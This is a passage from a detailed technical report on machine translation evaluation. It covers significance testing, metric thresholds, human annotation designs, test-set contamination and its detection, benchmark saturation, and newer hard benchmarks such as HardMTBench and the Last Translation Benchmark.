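Here m is the number of segments per document, and r is the correlation between the paired differences of segments in the same document. With ten segments per document and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The test then needs about 1,490 segments (149 documents) instead of 784. With only 784 segments, it would have the precision of about 413 independent ones.

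In Koehn's figures, the scores of neighbouring sentences are related, but the score differences between two systems may be less so, because a hard document is hard for both. The pilot can give a rough estimate of how related these differences are if it includes several segments from each of several documents. The bootstrap should redraw whole documents, because redrawing individual segments treats them as unrelated and makes the result look more certain than it is.

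No correction can fully make up for having very few documents in a test set. The English fiction in WMT25, for instance, all came from one story, so scores on it are weak evidence about fiction by other writers. It is usually better to score short passages from many documents than long passages from a few.

### Whether a reliable difference is large enough to notice

With enough segments, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. With 20,000 segments and a standard deviation of 20, a team could detect a gap of 0.4 points out of 100, which few readers would notice. When Kocmi and colleagues drew larger and larger samples from three WMT comparisons, the gap between the systems stayed about the same, while the p-value, the usual measure of significance, kept falling.

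They therefore asked how large a difference in a metric has to be before people are likely to prefer the same system. Their main data was a private collection of human ratings covering 6,530 pairs of systems in 94 languages. For each size of gap, they took the 300 pairs of systems closest to it and counted how often the metric and the human raters agreed on the better one. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results, which gave these thresholds:

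| Metric | 60% agreement | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | Never reached |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 |

All the differences in the table are in points on a scale of 0 to 100, and 50% agreement is no better than chance. If a paper reports a gain of 0.4 COMET-22 points that is highly significant because the test set was large, human raters would still prefer the new system in only a little over 70% of such cases. Outdated software caused an English–German error of 4.1 points in the COMET experiment, more than four times the gap needed for 90% agreement.

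The thresholds depend heavily on how similar the systems are. Human raters agreed with a gain of 2 BLEU points about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but about 55% of the time when different teams had built the two systems. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems, which fits what Callison-Burch and colleagues found in 2006. BLEU is still of some use to a developer testing an update, but it would be of very little use to the pump maker, whose two candidates come from different suppliers.

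The table is also less certain for current systems, partly because almost none of the systems in the study were large language models. Every metric matched human judgments less often on the newer systems, with CometKiwi-22 falling from 84.3% of pairs in 2019–2021 to 74.5% in 2022–2023. This may be because the systems became more alike, or because the texts and rating methods changed. When Kocmi and colleagues checked the thresholds on WMT's 2022 and 2023 data, COMET-22 did better than predicted and an older reference-free version of COMET did much worse. They advise against rejecting a result only because it falls below a threshold.

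Agreement about which system is better also doesn't show how much better it is. Human scores make the size of a difference easier to interpret than COMET scores do, because each band of the contrastive ESA scale has a practical description. Translations that score 65 to 80 need light proofreading, while those that score 85 to 100 need little or none. A 2-point difference in the average could mean that one translation in ten improves by 20 points, roughly the width of a band. If the pump maker translates 10,000 documents a year, 1,000 of them would then need noticeably less work. The same difference could also mean that every translation is slightly better and none needs less work. The company should therefore look at the distribution of scores as well as the average.

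### Scoring translations side by side

Human scores are expensive, so each hour of annotation should yield as much information as possible. In contrastive ESA, annotators see several translations side by side and read the source only once. In the English–Japanese trial, ten sets of translations (nine by machines and one by a human) appeared in different groupings.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per translated segment | Average disagreement between annotators | Average disagreement when an annotator scored the same translation twice | Errors marked per segment |
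|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points | 9.7 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points | 14.1 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points | 10.5 points | 1.5 |

The 31% time saving with three translations may have come partly from less thorough reading, since annotators also marked fewer errors. The re-annotation by Popov and colleagues showed that hurried annotation can hide real differences between systems.

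Annotators who scored the same translation again were more consistent when they saw three translations at a time than when they saw two. A team comparing two systems could therefore add a human translation as the third. This would take about 45% longer per source text than showing only the two systems' translations, but it would also show how far each system is from human quality.

A separate, smaller trial compared ordinary ESA with a version that used the new instructions and anchored scale but still showed one translation at a time. Annotators using the new version took longer (167 seconds per segment instead of 151), but they marked more errors (3.5 instead of 2.8) and their scores differed less (13.4 points instead of 15.9). Clearer instructions may be worthwhile even for a team that doesn't show translations side by side.

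### Choosing which systems to score

A team with many candidate systems can save effort by collecting fewer scores for the weak ones. WMT's dynamic sampling does this and also works on a smaller scale. With eight candidates, the ranking-based version would give the top system about 37% of the scores collected after the first round and the last system under 5%, whereas an even split would give each 12.5%.

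Zouhar and colleagues also tested a version that accounts for uncertainty. If the first system is already far ahead of the second, scoring it again adds little, so the program chooses the system for which one more score would do most to settle the order. With texts in random order, this version did about as well as the simpler one, scoring 0.950 against 0.951 for agreement with the full ranking. It has the practical advantage of handling systems that join late.

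Unequal sampling can bias average scores when the texts differ in difficulty. Suppose annotators start with the hardest texts, which often reveal the most about a system. A weak system that drops out early will have scores only on hard texts, so its average will look worse than it should. The researchers corrected for this by assuming that each score is the sum of the system's quality, the text's difficulty and random noise. They estimated quality and difficulty from the available scores and used them to fill in the missing ones.

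With this correction, and with texts ordered by difficulty per minute of annotation, ranking-based sampling reached 0.962, compared with 0.942 for giving every system the same number of scores with the same order of texts. When only two systems are left, the team should go back to scoring both on the same texts.

### Combining human and automatic scores

Prediction-powered evaluation uses a cheap metric to make a small number of human scores more precise. People score a random sample of the texts, and the metric scores all of them. The estimated difference between the two systems is:

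estimate = H + λ × (F_rest − F_sample)

H is the average difference in human scores on the sample. F_sample is the average difference in metric scores on the same texts, and F_rest is the average difference in metric scores on the remaining texts. The weight λ depends on how strongly the human and metric scores correlate.

Suppose people score 200 passages and rate the new system 3 points higher on average. The metric scores it 1 point higher on those passages but only 0.5 points higher on 800 others, so the sample probably favored the new system slightly. If λ is 2, the estimated difference becomes 3 + 2 × (0.5 − 1) = 2 points.

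This approach works even if the metric is biased. If the metric scores one system too high by the same amount everywhere, the bias appears in both F_rest and F_sample and cancels out. If the metric is useless, λ is close to zero and the human average hardly changes. However, the human-scored texts have to be a random sample of the whole, so the correction no longer works if annotators receive only the hardest passages.

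When the metric scores many more texts than people do, the share of human scores saved is approximately the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the human scores, 0.5 saves 25% and 0.7 saves 49%. The saving is smaller when there are fewer extra texts. If people score 200 passages and the metric alone scores another 800, the saving is about four-fifths as large.

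Gao and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing samples from six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. Each sample had 20 to 200 segments scored by humans and 800 scored only by the metric. They checked how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true difference in human scores. Intervals based only on GEMBA, an LLM judge, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The combined method's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human scores alone. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals, though by much less than the trained metric MetricX.

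With very few human scores, the standard version of the test can produce too many false positives. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test, similar to approximate randomisation, as a more reliable alternative for small samples. The saving may also be modest for today's best systems. On WMT25 texts, the best method that Wu and colleagues tried had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with human judgements. The saving depends on a different kind of correlation, but a similar value for that correlation would save only about 10%.

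The table below estimates the work needed to detect a 2-point difference between two systems. It uses the annotation times from the English–Japanese trial and assumes a standard deviation of 20 throughout.

| Design | Segments scored by people | Annotation time |
|---|---|---|
| One translation at a time, unrelated segments | 784 | 34 hours |
| Two side by side, unrelated segments | 784 | 24 hours |
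| Two side by side, plus a metric with a correlation of 0.5 on many more texts | 588 | 18 hours |
| Two side by side, ten segments per document, no metric | 1,490 | 46 hours |

The choice of documents can matter as much as the annotation method. Taking ten segments from each document nearly doubles the work, which more than cancels the time saved by showing translations side by side. Translators and annotators need some context, but they can read the surrounding text without scoring all of it.

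## Checking whether the test texts were in the training data

A system trained on the test texts can outscore a better system that was not, and scoring more segments will not correct the error. Researchers call this problem contamination. It can happen when a team splits its own data carelessly, but public test sets also enter training data in other ways, often without the developer's knowledge.

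### How public test sets reach a model

Language models learn largely from web crawls. The English sentences in FLORES came from Wikimedia sites, so a crawler can collect them without finding the test set. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, searched their own training data for texts from WMT 2023 and FLORES. They counted an item as contaminated if a single matching passage covered more than 70% of its source or its reference, and discarded 681 of 10,172 WMT items and 900 of 3,036 FLORES items.

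Copies of a test set are harder to keep out of training data than the original. WMT25's files are on GitHub, where anyone can copy and repost them. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes a search of a multilingual training collection whose creators said they had excluded FLORES. The search found no trace of FLORES for 72% of the 208 languages, but the Samoan data contained 7,155 matches with the openings of FLORES sentences, an average of more than three per sentence in the set.

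Test sets can also enter training data through instruction data, which consists of tasks with example answers. The multilingual collection xP3, which was used to train the model BLOOMZ, includes translation exercises made from FLORES-200.

Other developers reuse old test sets on purpose, because professional translations are good and scarce. Examples include the translation models ALMA (*A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, 2023), IKUN (*IKUN for WMT24 General MT Task*, 2024), Tencent's Hunyuan-MT (*Hunyuan-MT Technical Report*, 2025) and MiLMMT-46 (Shang, Gao and colleagues, *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, 2026).

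| Model | WMT test sets in its training data | FLORES sentences | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 2017–2020 | Development and test | None reported |
| IKUN | 2016–2023 | Test sentences included | NTREX-128 |
| Hunyuan-MT | "Past" sets, years not given | Development only | None reported |
| MiLMMT-46 | 2015–2023 | Development only | NTREX-128, BOUQuET |

Developers can legitimately train on a public test set as long as they test on something else. ALMA, for example, was trained on FLORES texts, and its developers tested it on WMT's 2022 texts for most languages. But a later researcher who hasn't read how ALMA was trained may test it on FLORES and get a score that doesn't show how well it translates unseen texts.

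WMT itself permitted this practice in its 2026 model compression task, in which teams made Google's Gemma 3 12B smaller and faster. According to Gowda, Gaido and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression*, teams in the constrained track could use "test sets from previous WMT editions for calibration or fine-tuning". The organisers ran every system themselves on unpublished 2026 texts, so this does not compromise the official results. Anyone who later tests one of the compressed models on WMT25 would first have to find out whether the team had used that test set.

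MiLMMT-46 also shows how test material can enter training through synthetic data. Shang and colleagues took only the source texts from the old test sets, had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 translate them, and kept the translations that automatic metrics scored highest. The model was therefore trained on the test sources paired with high-scoring translations, but a search of that stage's data for the official references would find nothing.

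### How much contamination raises a score

Kocyigit and colleagues measured the effect by contaminating models on purpose. They trained two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 325 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of web text and translations, after removing items from the tests that overlapped with this data. They then resumed training from saved copies of each half-trained model, with WMT 2023 test texts mixed in. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference from the clean model came from those texts.

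The experiment had more than 40 conditions, which varied three things:

- **What the model saw:** the source texts alone, the references alone, or aligned pairs in the same format as the later test.
- **When it saw them:** 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or spread between the 30% and 90% points.
- **How often:** one, 10 or 100 copies.

The table shows the average change in BLEU over 13 language directions when the texts appeared 90% of the way through.

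| Material added | Model size | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources only | 1 billion | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Sources only | 8 billion | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| References only | 1 billion | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| References only | 8 billion | −0.1 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Aligned pairs | 1 billion | +1.1 | +3.4 | +5.2 |
| Aligned pairs | 8 billion | +2.0 | +8.0 | +14.6 |

Adding only the source texts to the training data had almost no effect on scores, and adding only the reference translations had little. Adding sources paired with their references had a large effect, especially on the bigger model. With 100 copies of the pairs, that model's BLEU score from English into Czech rose from 22.7 to 44.9. The largest gain in any condition was about 30 points. Scores on MetricX, a trained metric, also improved greatly, so the effect was not limited to BLEU.

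The timing of exposure also mattered. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 copies of the German–English pairs early in training, its score jumped to around 70 BLEU, then fell to about 40 as training continued. The uncontaminated model finished at 33.6. Later exposure produced a smaller jump but a higher final score, and spreading the copies through training generally had the largest lasting effect. This is a problem for public test sets, because copies scattered across the web would be spread through training in roughly the same way.

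Test sets often store sources and references in separate files, so training data may contain both without pairing them. Kocyigit and colleagues tested this case with a single copy of each text. Scores were inflated more than with references alone but less than with aligned pairs.

Even aligned pairs had almost no effect when the model had no other training data in the source language. The researchers deliberately left Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba out of the training data, then added FLORES translations from these languages into English. After 100 copies, no score had risen by more than 0.7 BLEU, and all were still below 2. A model apparently needs some knowledge of a language before it can benefit from leaked translations.

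The researchers could afford only one training run per condition, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The largest model was also small by current standards. The effect was stronger in the larger of the two models, but this does not establish how strong it would be in a leading model of 2026.

### Leaks that spread between languages

The best-documented case is BLOOMZ. In *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) left BLOOMZ's FLORES scores out of their comparison because they suspected that xP3, the dataset used to fine-tune it, contained FLORES texts. To test this, they took 1,000 English sentences from news published between August and October 2023 and had experts translate them into Chinese. BLOOMZ did much worse on these than on FLORES, while the other models scored about the same on both. *The Belebele Benchmark*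 (2023), which introduced a reading test built on FLORES texts, also reported only very limited results for BLOOMZ.

*When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the leak. BLOOMZ scored between 40 and 90 BLEU on FLORES when translating into languages such as Tamil and Malayalam. On two other collections, it scored close to zero from English into Tamil, Malayalam and Odia.

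The model even scored above 10 BLEU when translating from Ewe and Maori, which it was not trained on, into some of the languages it was trained on. FLORES has the same sentences in every language, so a model that has memorised the Tamil version can sometimes produce it from a source in a language it can barely translate. Tan and colleagues reproduced this effect by training Llama 3.1 8B on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages until it had memorised them. Its BLEU scores then rose by up to 16 points in most directions it had not been trained on, such as French to Tamil. Its COMET scores fell in nearly all directions, which suggests that it was reproducing some memorised sentences and translating the rest worse than before.

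This result can be reconciled with the finding that references alone do little, because Tan and colleagues' model had learned each reference as the translation of an English source, whereas Kocyigit and colleagues inserted references without their sources. Once a model has learned a reference as a translation, the same sentence in another source language may be enough to make it reproduce that reference. A developer who has trained on English–Tamil pairs from a multilingual test set therefore cannot treat the set's French–Tamil direction as unseen.

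### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test texts. Kocyigit and colleagues looked for eight-token matches, extended each as far as possible, and calculated how much of the test item it covered. The source and the reference need separate searches, because a match on both is much more worrying than a match on only one.

Some matches are harmless. In the WMT 2023 set, the items that matched on both sides were mostly simple sentences that are common on the web, such as a pointer to a privacy policy. The search can also miss real contamination because it depends on shared wording. It may miss a paraphrase, and *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that versions in another language are hard to catch by matching surface text. The larger obstacle is that most leading developers do not release their training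 data, so only they can run the search.

### Comparing old and new texts

Outsiders can compare a model's scores on texts from before and after its training cut-off, as Zhu and colleagues did. A fall in the score is not enough by itself, because the newer texts may simply be harder. The comparison needs at least one other system that has probably not seen either set. Kocyigit and colleagues' 8-billion model, translating from English into German, shows why:

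| Model | BLEU on WMT 2023 | BLEU on WMT 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.95 | 24.01 | 6.94 |
| Trained on one copy of the 2023 pairs | 34.34 | 25.13 | 9.21 |
| Trained on 100 copies | 47.55 | 26.14 | 21.41 |

The clean model also lost almost seven points, so about that much of the fall comes from differences between the texts. With 100 copies in the training data, the extra fall is 14.5 points, which would be hard to explain without contamination. With one copy, it is only 2.3 points, and two unrelated systems could easily differ by that much because one is better at, say, social media posts. The method therefore detects heavy contamination but not light contamination, which can still affect scores enough to change a ranking.

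It also assumes that the stated cut-off date is right. A developer may give the date of the last web crawl but later fine-tune the model on newer material.

### Changing the test items

Another approach is to alter the test and see whether the score collapses. Tan and colleagues found that paraphrasing the source often fails to make this happen. They had Llama translate the FLORES sentences from Portuguese into other languages, which gave new source texts with the same meaning. BLOOMZ still scored 79 BLEU when translating the new Vietnamese sources into Tamil. Direct paraphrases of the Vietnamese lowered the score only to 62, still far too high for a model that can hardly translate into Tamil.

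Names of people and places usually survived these changes, so the researchers replaced them. BLOOMZ lost 5 to 10 points when one name in a sentence changed and 10 to 20 when all did. Llama, the uncontaminated comparison, lost about 5 and 10 points respectively. Some loss is inevitable, because a correct translation of the new sentence contains the new names and the old reference does not. Only a loss greater than that of an uncontaminated system suggests memorisation, and BLOOMZ's extra loss was modest.

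Another option is to commission a new reference for the old source text, which lowers the BLEU score of a system that reproduces the old reference word for word. A human rater or a trained metric would still give the reproduced translation a high score, since it is probably a good one. New source texts with new translations avoid this problem but cost more.

### Asking the model to complete the text

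In a completion probe, the tester gives a model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it produces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) examined how often this probe gives a wrong result, using seven open models and mathematics problems.

Short endings are easy to guess. One model appeared to remember 31.5% of the problems when eight words or fewer were missing, but only 5.5% when at least 25 were missing. When models were given 80% of the text of problems written after the models' release, they still completed 6.2% of them word for word. When given 60% or less, they completed none. Anand therefore recommends giving at most 60% of the text and leaving at least 15 words to complete.

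Most single-sentence test sets contain sentences too short for checking whether a model can complete a text from its first 60%. A 20-word sentence leaves only eight words to complete, and a sentence needs about 38 words to leave 15. WMT's segments of around 100 words are better suited to this test.

The probe also misses contamination. In an earlier study, one model recited 54.6% of a benchmark's problems, but a model derived from it recited only 2.6% in Anand's test. The second model may still have benefited from the contamination without being able to reproduce the exact wording, although Anand could not prove this. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) points out that providers of commercial models may also block long passages of memorised text. If a model fails to recite a translation test, that is therefore weak evidence that it never saw the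 test.

### Statistical tests for contamination

Some tests look for subtler traces of the training data, such as the order of the examples. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) checked whether models assigned a higher probability to a test set in its published order than in 768 random orders. The order should make no difference to a model that wasn't trained on the test set. All seven models tested assigned a higher probability to FLORES in its published order, including the version of Llama 3.1 that Tan and colleagues used as their uncontaminated comparison.

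Both studies could be right about Llama. It may have been trained on FLORES without memorising enough to raise its translation scores, which looked normal. The order test doesn't measure the extent of contamination, and it can give a false positive if neighbouring sentences come from the same article, because their natural order is then easier to predict. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) still relies on these results for FLORES, so its table covers no recent models.

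Newer detectors have not solved the problem. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of them on 25 models, and they were right in 201 of 335 cases. The best one compares how well a model predicts the test texts with how well it predicts similar texts that were certainly not in its training data. It worked fairly well when the two sets were closely matched but raised false alarms when they were not. Test set makers could help by holding back a random part of the set for such comparisons. The other two detectors either needed more text than a typical test set contains or could not tell which part of a dataset a model had been trained on.

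### How much a clean result is worth

A detector may find nothing because the test set is clean, or because the detector is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the number of test items needed:

n = (2.49 / (a × e))²

Here a is the share of test items that the model has seen. The detector's strength, e, is the difference between its average scores for seen and unseen texts, divided by the standard deviation of its scores for unseen texts. The 2.49 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting contamination and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

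If e is 0.5, the check needs about 100 items when the model has seen half of them, and about 2,500 when it has seen a tenth. The FLORES+ test set has 1,012 sentences per language, so at this value of e the check could reliably detect contamination only if the model had seen at least 16% of them.

The formula is only a starting point. When Shihab and colleagues tested it directly, its recommended numbers were inaccurate in all nine cases, and they advise simulating the actual test instead. The detector's strength also depends on the kind of exposure. In their experiments, exact copies left a clearer trace than paraphrases.

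Researchers who report finding no contamination should name their method, the access they had and the smallest amount of contamination they could have detected. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that a transparent record of the training data is still the most reliable evidence. The translation cases support this. Researchers became suspicious of BLOOMZ because its developers had documented their data, and the reuse of test sets in ALMA and MiLMMT-46 is known for the same reason, so models whose developers disclose less may appear less contaminated than they are.

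### Why new and private texts are safer for a time

Using recent texts is the simplest protection for a shared task, because few models can have trained on them. However, some texts that seem recent, like WMT25's two Japanese stories, are older works that an archive has only recently published. Parts of new texts may also have appeared before, in quotations, standard phrases or press releases. Kocyigit and colleagues found that 162 source texts from WMT's 2024 round overlapped heavily with the data they used for training, which took its translations from the 2023 task.

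The protection also ends once the organisers publish the texts. Comparing models from 2025 and late 2026 on WMT25 may therefore favour the newer ones, even if no developer intended to cheat.

A private test set is safer only until its owner sends it out or publishes it. A translation service that keeps the pump maker's test texts normally has only the sources, and training on sources alone did almost no harm in the controlled experiment. The risk is greater if staff correct the output in the provider's editing tool, because the provider may then receive the sources paired with their corrected translations.

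Some private test sets contain text that was already in the training data. If the pump maker put its manuals online in both English and German, web crawlers could have collected the pairs years before anyone selected them for a test. This is more likely to matter for languages with little text online, because developers draw on the same few sources. Internal documents, such as the hospital's discharge letters, avoid the problem. For manuals, the company can commission reference translations before a new product's launch and run the comparison before it publishes the manual in either language.

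## Checking whether a test set has become too easy

A test set can also lose its value because systems improve. Once strong systems make very few errors on its texts, it can no longer show which of them is better, even if none of them was trained on it. Researchers call this saturation.

### How rare errors hide differences

Suppose system B makes a quarter fewer serious errors than system A. On a hard test set, A makes a serious error in 20% of segments and B in 15%. On an easy one, the figures are 2% and 1.5%. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, a team needs about 900 segments for an 80% chance of detecting the difference on the hard set, and about 10,800 on the easy one.

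Automatic metrics add a second problem, because a metric may score one system's wording higher even when both translations are correct. Suppose a metric deducts 20 points for a serious error and gives A's style an extra half point on every segment:

| Test set | B's advantage from fewer errors | A's advantage from wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.0 point | 0.5 points | B wins by 0.5 |
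| Easy | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | A wins by 0.4 |

A metric's bias is the same on an easy test set as on a harder one, but on the easy set it outweighs the difference in errors. In their report on Cohere's translation model, Kocmi and colleagues say errors on WMT's 2024 texts are becoming so rare that differences in xCOMET scores depend more on the metric's bias toward certain words.

Human scores from that round also suggest saturation. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100. The top English-to-Spanish systems made hardly any errors.

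A good way to check whether a test set has become too easy is to have people mark the serious errors in a random sample of the best system's translations. If they find almost none, the set has little room left to show improvement. This is a better check than looking for similar scores, since two equally good systems will also score alike on a hard set.

Saturation is a bigger problem for researchers than for buyers. If both candidate systems translate a random sample of the pump maker's manuals almost without error, either will do for manuals, and the company can choose on price. Switching to harder texts just to produce a winner would make the test less relevant. But a researcher testing whether a new method improves translation needs harder texts.

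### One system on two test sets

Kocmi and colleagues tried to measure how much harder WMT's texts had become. They had people use ESA to mark errors in one system's translations of the 2024 and 2026 test sets. They don't name the system, but say it is better than Cohere's general-purpose model Command A+ and worse than Cohere's new translation model.

| Target language | Segments with a major error, WMT24 | Segments with a major error, WMT26 | Change in percentage points |
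|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% | +20.7 |
| Arabic | 19.7% | 34.9% | +15.2 |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% | +14.3 |
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% | +14.2 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6% | 17.5% | +10.9 |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% | +6.3 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 14.4% | 18.1% | +3.7 |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% | −0.4 |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% | −10.6 |
| Average | 15.8% | 24.0% | +8.2 |

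The share rose in seven of the nine languages but fell sharply in Korean and slightly in Italian. Kocmi and colleagues describe WMT24 as "nearly solved" for widely used languages, but this system still made a major error in about one in six segments, and in three in ten for Korean. A test set can therefore be close to saturation in Portuguese and far from it in Korean. Difficulty also varies by type of text, and the researchers found that software texts were the easiest part of WMT26.

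The researchers advise some caution. The two evaluations took place in different months, with partly different annotators and different competing systems. The labels on the scoring scale had also changed, though the researchers argue that this hardly affected the marking of major errors. Segment length could matter too, because a longer segment has more chances to contain an error. A system that makes a major error in 8% of 50-word segments would make at least one in about 15% of 100-word segments.

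The authors also have an interest in the result, partly because the lead author helps organise WMT's general task. In Cohere's own comparison, its new model came first on WMT26 but scored below DeepL, Google Translate and Command A+ on WMT24++, which reuses the 2024 English texts. Evidence that the 2024 texts are too easy therefore helps the company explain the weaker result. Kocmi also co-wrote the study of WMT24's human scores, so the two findings are not fully independent.

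### How WMT25 selected harder texts

WMT's organisers responded to saturation with difficulty sampling, which means choosing source texts that are likely to be hard to translate. For WMT25 they used Sentinel, a model trained on human ratings of past translations to predict translation quality from the source text alone. It rates "City get a nice easy draw at home", a compressed line of football news, as difficult, and the headline "Developing the next generation of hybrid vehicles in Europe" as easy.

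The organisers ran Sentinel on every paragraph, averaged its quality predictions for each document and kept the documents with the lowest averages. They then read the selected texts and removed the garbled ones. For speech, they started with about 2,700 videos per language, discarded 90% of the clips after sampling, and kept about a third of the rest after checking them by hand.

The organisers did not use the method in domains such as fiction because there were too few texts to choose from. The table shows the top human score in each domain, averaged over 11 of the 12 language pairs from English that annotators scored with ESA. It leaves out Maasai, for which no system scored above 18.

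| Domain | Difficulty sampling | Average of the top scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | No | 94.5 |
| Social media posts | Yes | 89.0 |
| News | Yes | 87.5 |
| Speech | Yes | 82.8 |

Fiction, the only one of the four without difficulty sampling, had the highest scores. In the WMT25 findings, Kocmi and colleagues call this surprising and suggest the missing sampling as one explanation. Another is that annotators mark errors, so an error-free translation can score highly even if it loses the author's voice. Speech had the lowest scores, probably because most systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The organisers collected no human scores for a random selection of news, so we cannot tell from the table how much the sampling affected the scores.

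Overall, WMT25 left more room for improvement than WMT24. For most segments, at least one system produced a near-perfect translation, but even the best system for a language often scored below 90.

Sentinel is only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two texts is harder to translate. Proietti and colleagues compared an earlier version's predictions with human scores for each system in WMT24 and found an average rank correlation of 0.18. If there were no ties, it ordered about 59% of pairs correctly. Ranking texts by length alone gave 0.12, and asking GPT-4o how difficult they were gave 0.08. Even ranking texts by their true average scores would have reached only 0.22, partly because a text that is hard for one system or language may be easy for another. Selecting texts with such a weak predictor can still make a test set harder on average when there are many to choose from.

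Selecting texts with Sentinel may also bias the test set. Sentinel tends to choose long texts, though it does not seem to favour texts full of mistakes. It was better than usual at predicting which texts would be hard for ONLINE-B, an anonymous online service, and worse than usual for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A test set built with Sentinel could therefore be unusually hard for ONLINE-B and easy for Gemini, although Proietti and colleagues say the pattern may be due to chance.

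### When a harder test separates only the weaker systems

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HardMTBench*, describe another way to choose hard texts. The team, from Tencent, started with about 85,000 pairs of Chinese and English texts on 12 subjects, including law, medicine and history. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how much specialist knowledge each pair required (D) and how hard it was to translate (F), and listed its technical terms. The team turned the number of terms, adjusted for length, into a third score (T), and combined all three:

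hardness = 0.4 × D + 0.4 × F + 0.2 × T

The full set contains 10,000 pairs, made up of the 833 or 834 hardest in each subject, with a minimum for smaller topics where possible. Two or more bilingual annotators checked 600 of the pairs and judged 95% of the reference translations adequate. If the unchecked pairs are similar, about 500 references in the full set are inadequate, which could unfairly lower some scores.

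Li and colleagues then used an LLM judge to compare 22 systems on the new set and on FLORES-200, counting versions of a model with and without a reasoning step as separate systems. The second column of figures below comes from their published scores.

| Direction and test set | Gap between first and last | Gap between first and ninth |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, FLORES-200 | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Chinese to English, HardMTBench | 15.7 | 1.2 |
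| English to Chinese, FLORES-200 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| English to Chinese, HardMTBench | 14.4 | 2.6 |

The harder set nearly doubled the overall range, as the researchers emphasise, but from Chinese into English the extra range came from the weaker systems. The nine best were almost as close together as before. Microsoft Translator, for example, fell from 89.4 to 77.8, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 94.9 to 91.4. From English into Chinese, the harder set separated the best systems more clearly. Anyone building a hard test set to compare the best systems should therefore check the gaps between them, because the overall range can be misleading.

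The system rankings also changed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two sets. The new set may not stay hard for long. HardMTBench appeared in May 2026, and *Hy-MT3* reports that by November Tencent's next model scored 88.9 on it, compared with 81.4 for its predecessor. Those scores come from a different LLM-based method, so they are not comparable with the scores in the table.

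### The Last Translation Benchmark

Researchers can collect texts that current systems have already got wrong, rather than predict which texts will be hard. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) did this for the Last Translation Benchmark, whose name they describe as hyperbole. The first version contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages, which contributors submitted by 1 September 2026. Most are short texts, with an average of 20 words, and 73% are for translation into English. A few use images, audio or video.

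The process works like this:

1. A contributor enters a source text and a correct translation.
2. The website shows translations by up to ten systems.
3. The contributor looks for errors they have in common and writes verification rules, each describing one thing that a correct translation has to get right.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks every translation against every rule. The example qualifies only if the human translation passes all the rules and no more than two of the ten systems do.
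5. Another contributor who knows both languages checks that a human expert could translate the text and that the error matters.

Contributors made about ten attempts for every valid example. Those with at least ten accepted examples could become co-authors.

One example is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The word "men's" shows that the nurses are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech as *sestry*, the plural of *sestra*. Under the verification rule, the translation should not use *sestra* or a similar word, because it implies that the nurses are female. All three systems fail, while the human translation passes because it uses *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers.

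An LLM judge that gives a general quality score would have to detect the clue unaided, and may miss it for the same reason the translation system did. A judge given the rule only has to check one word. Zouhar and colleagues call a model that does this a verifier.

Twenty-nine systems were tested on 911 of the text examples, chosen for difficulty, variety and a balance of languages. In the table, Gemma 4 is both the verifier and the generic judge. In a separate test, 22 people rated translations of 317 examples, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

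| Translator | Passed all rules | Generic judge's score | Human score without rules | Human score with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
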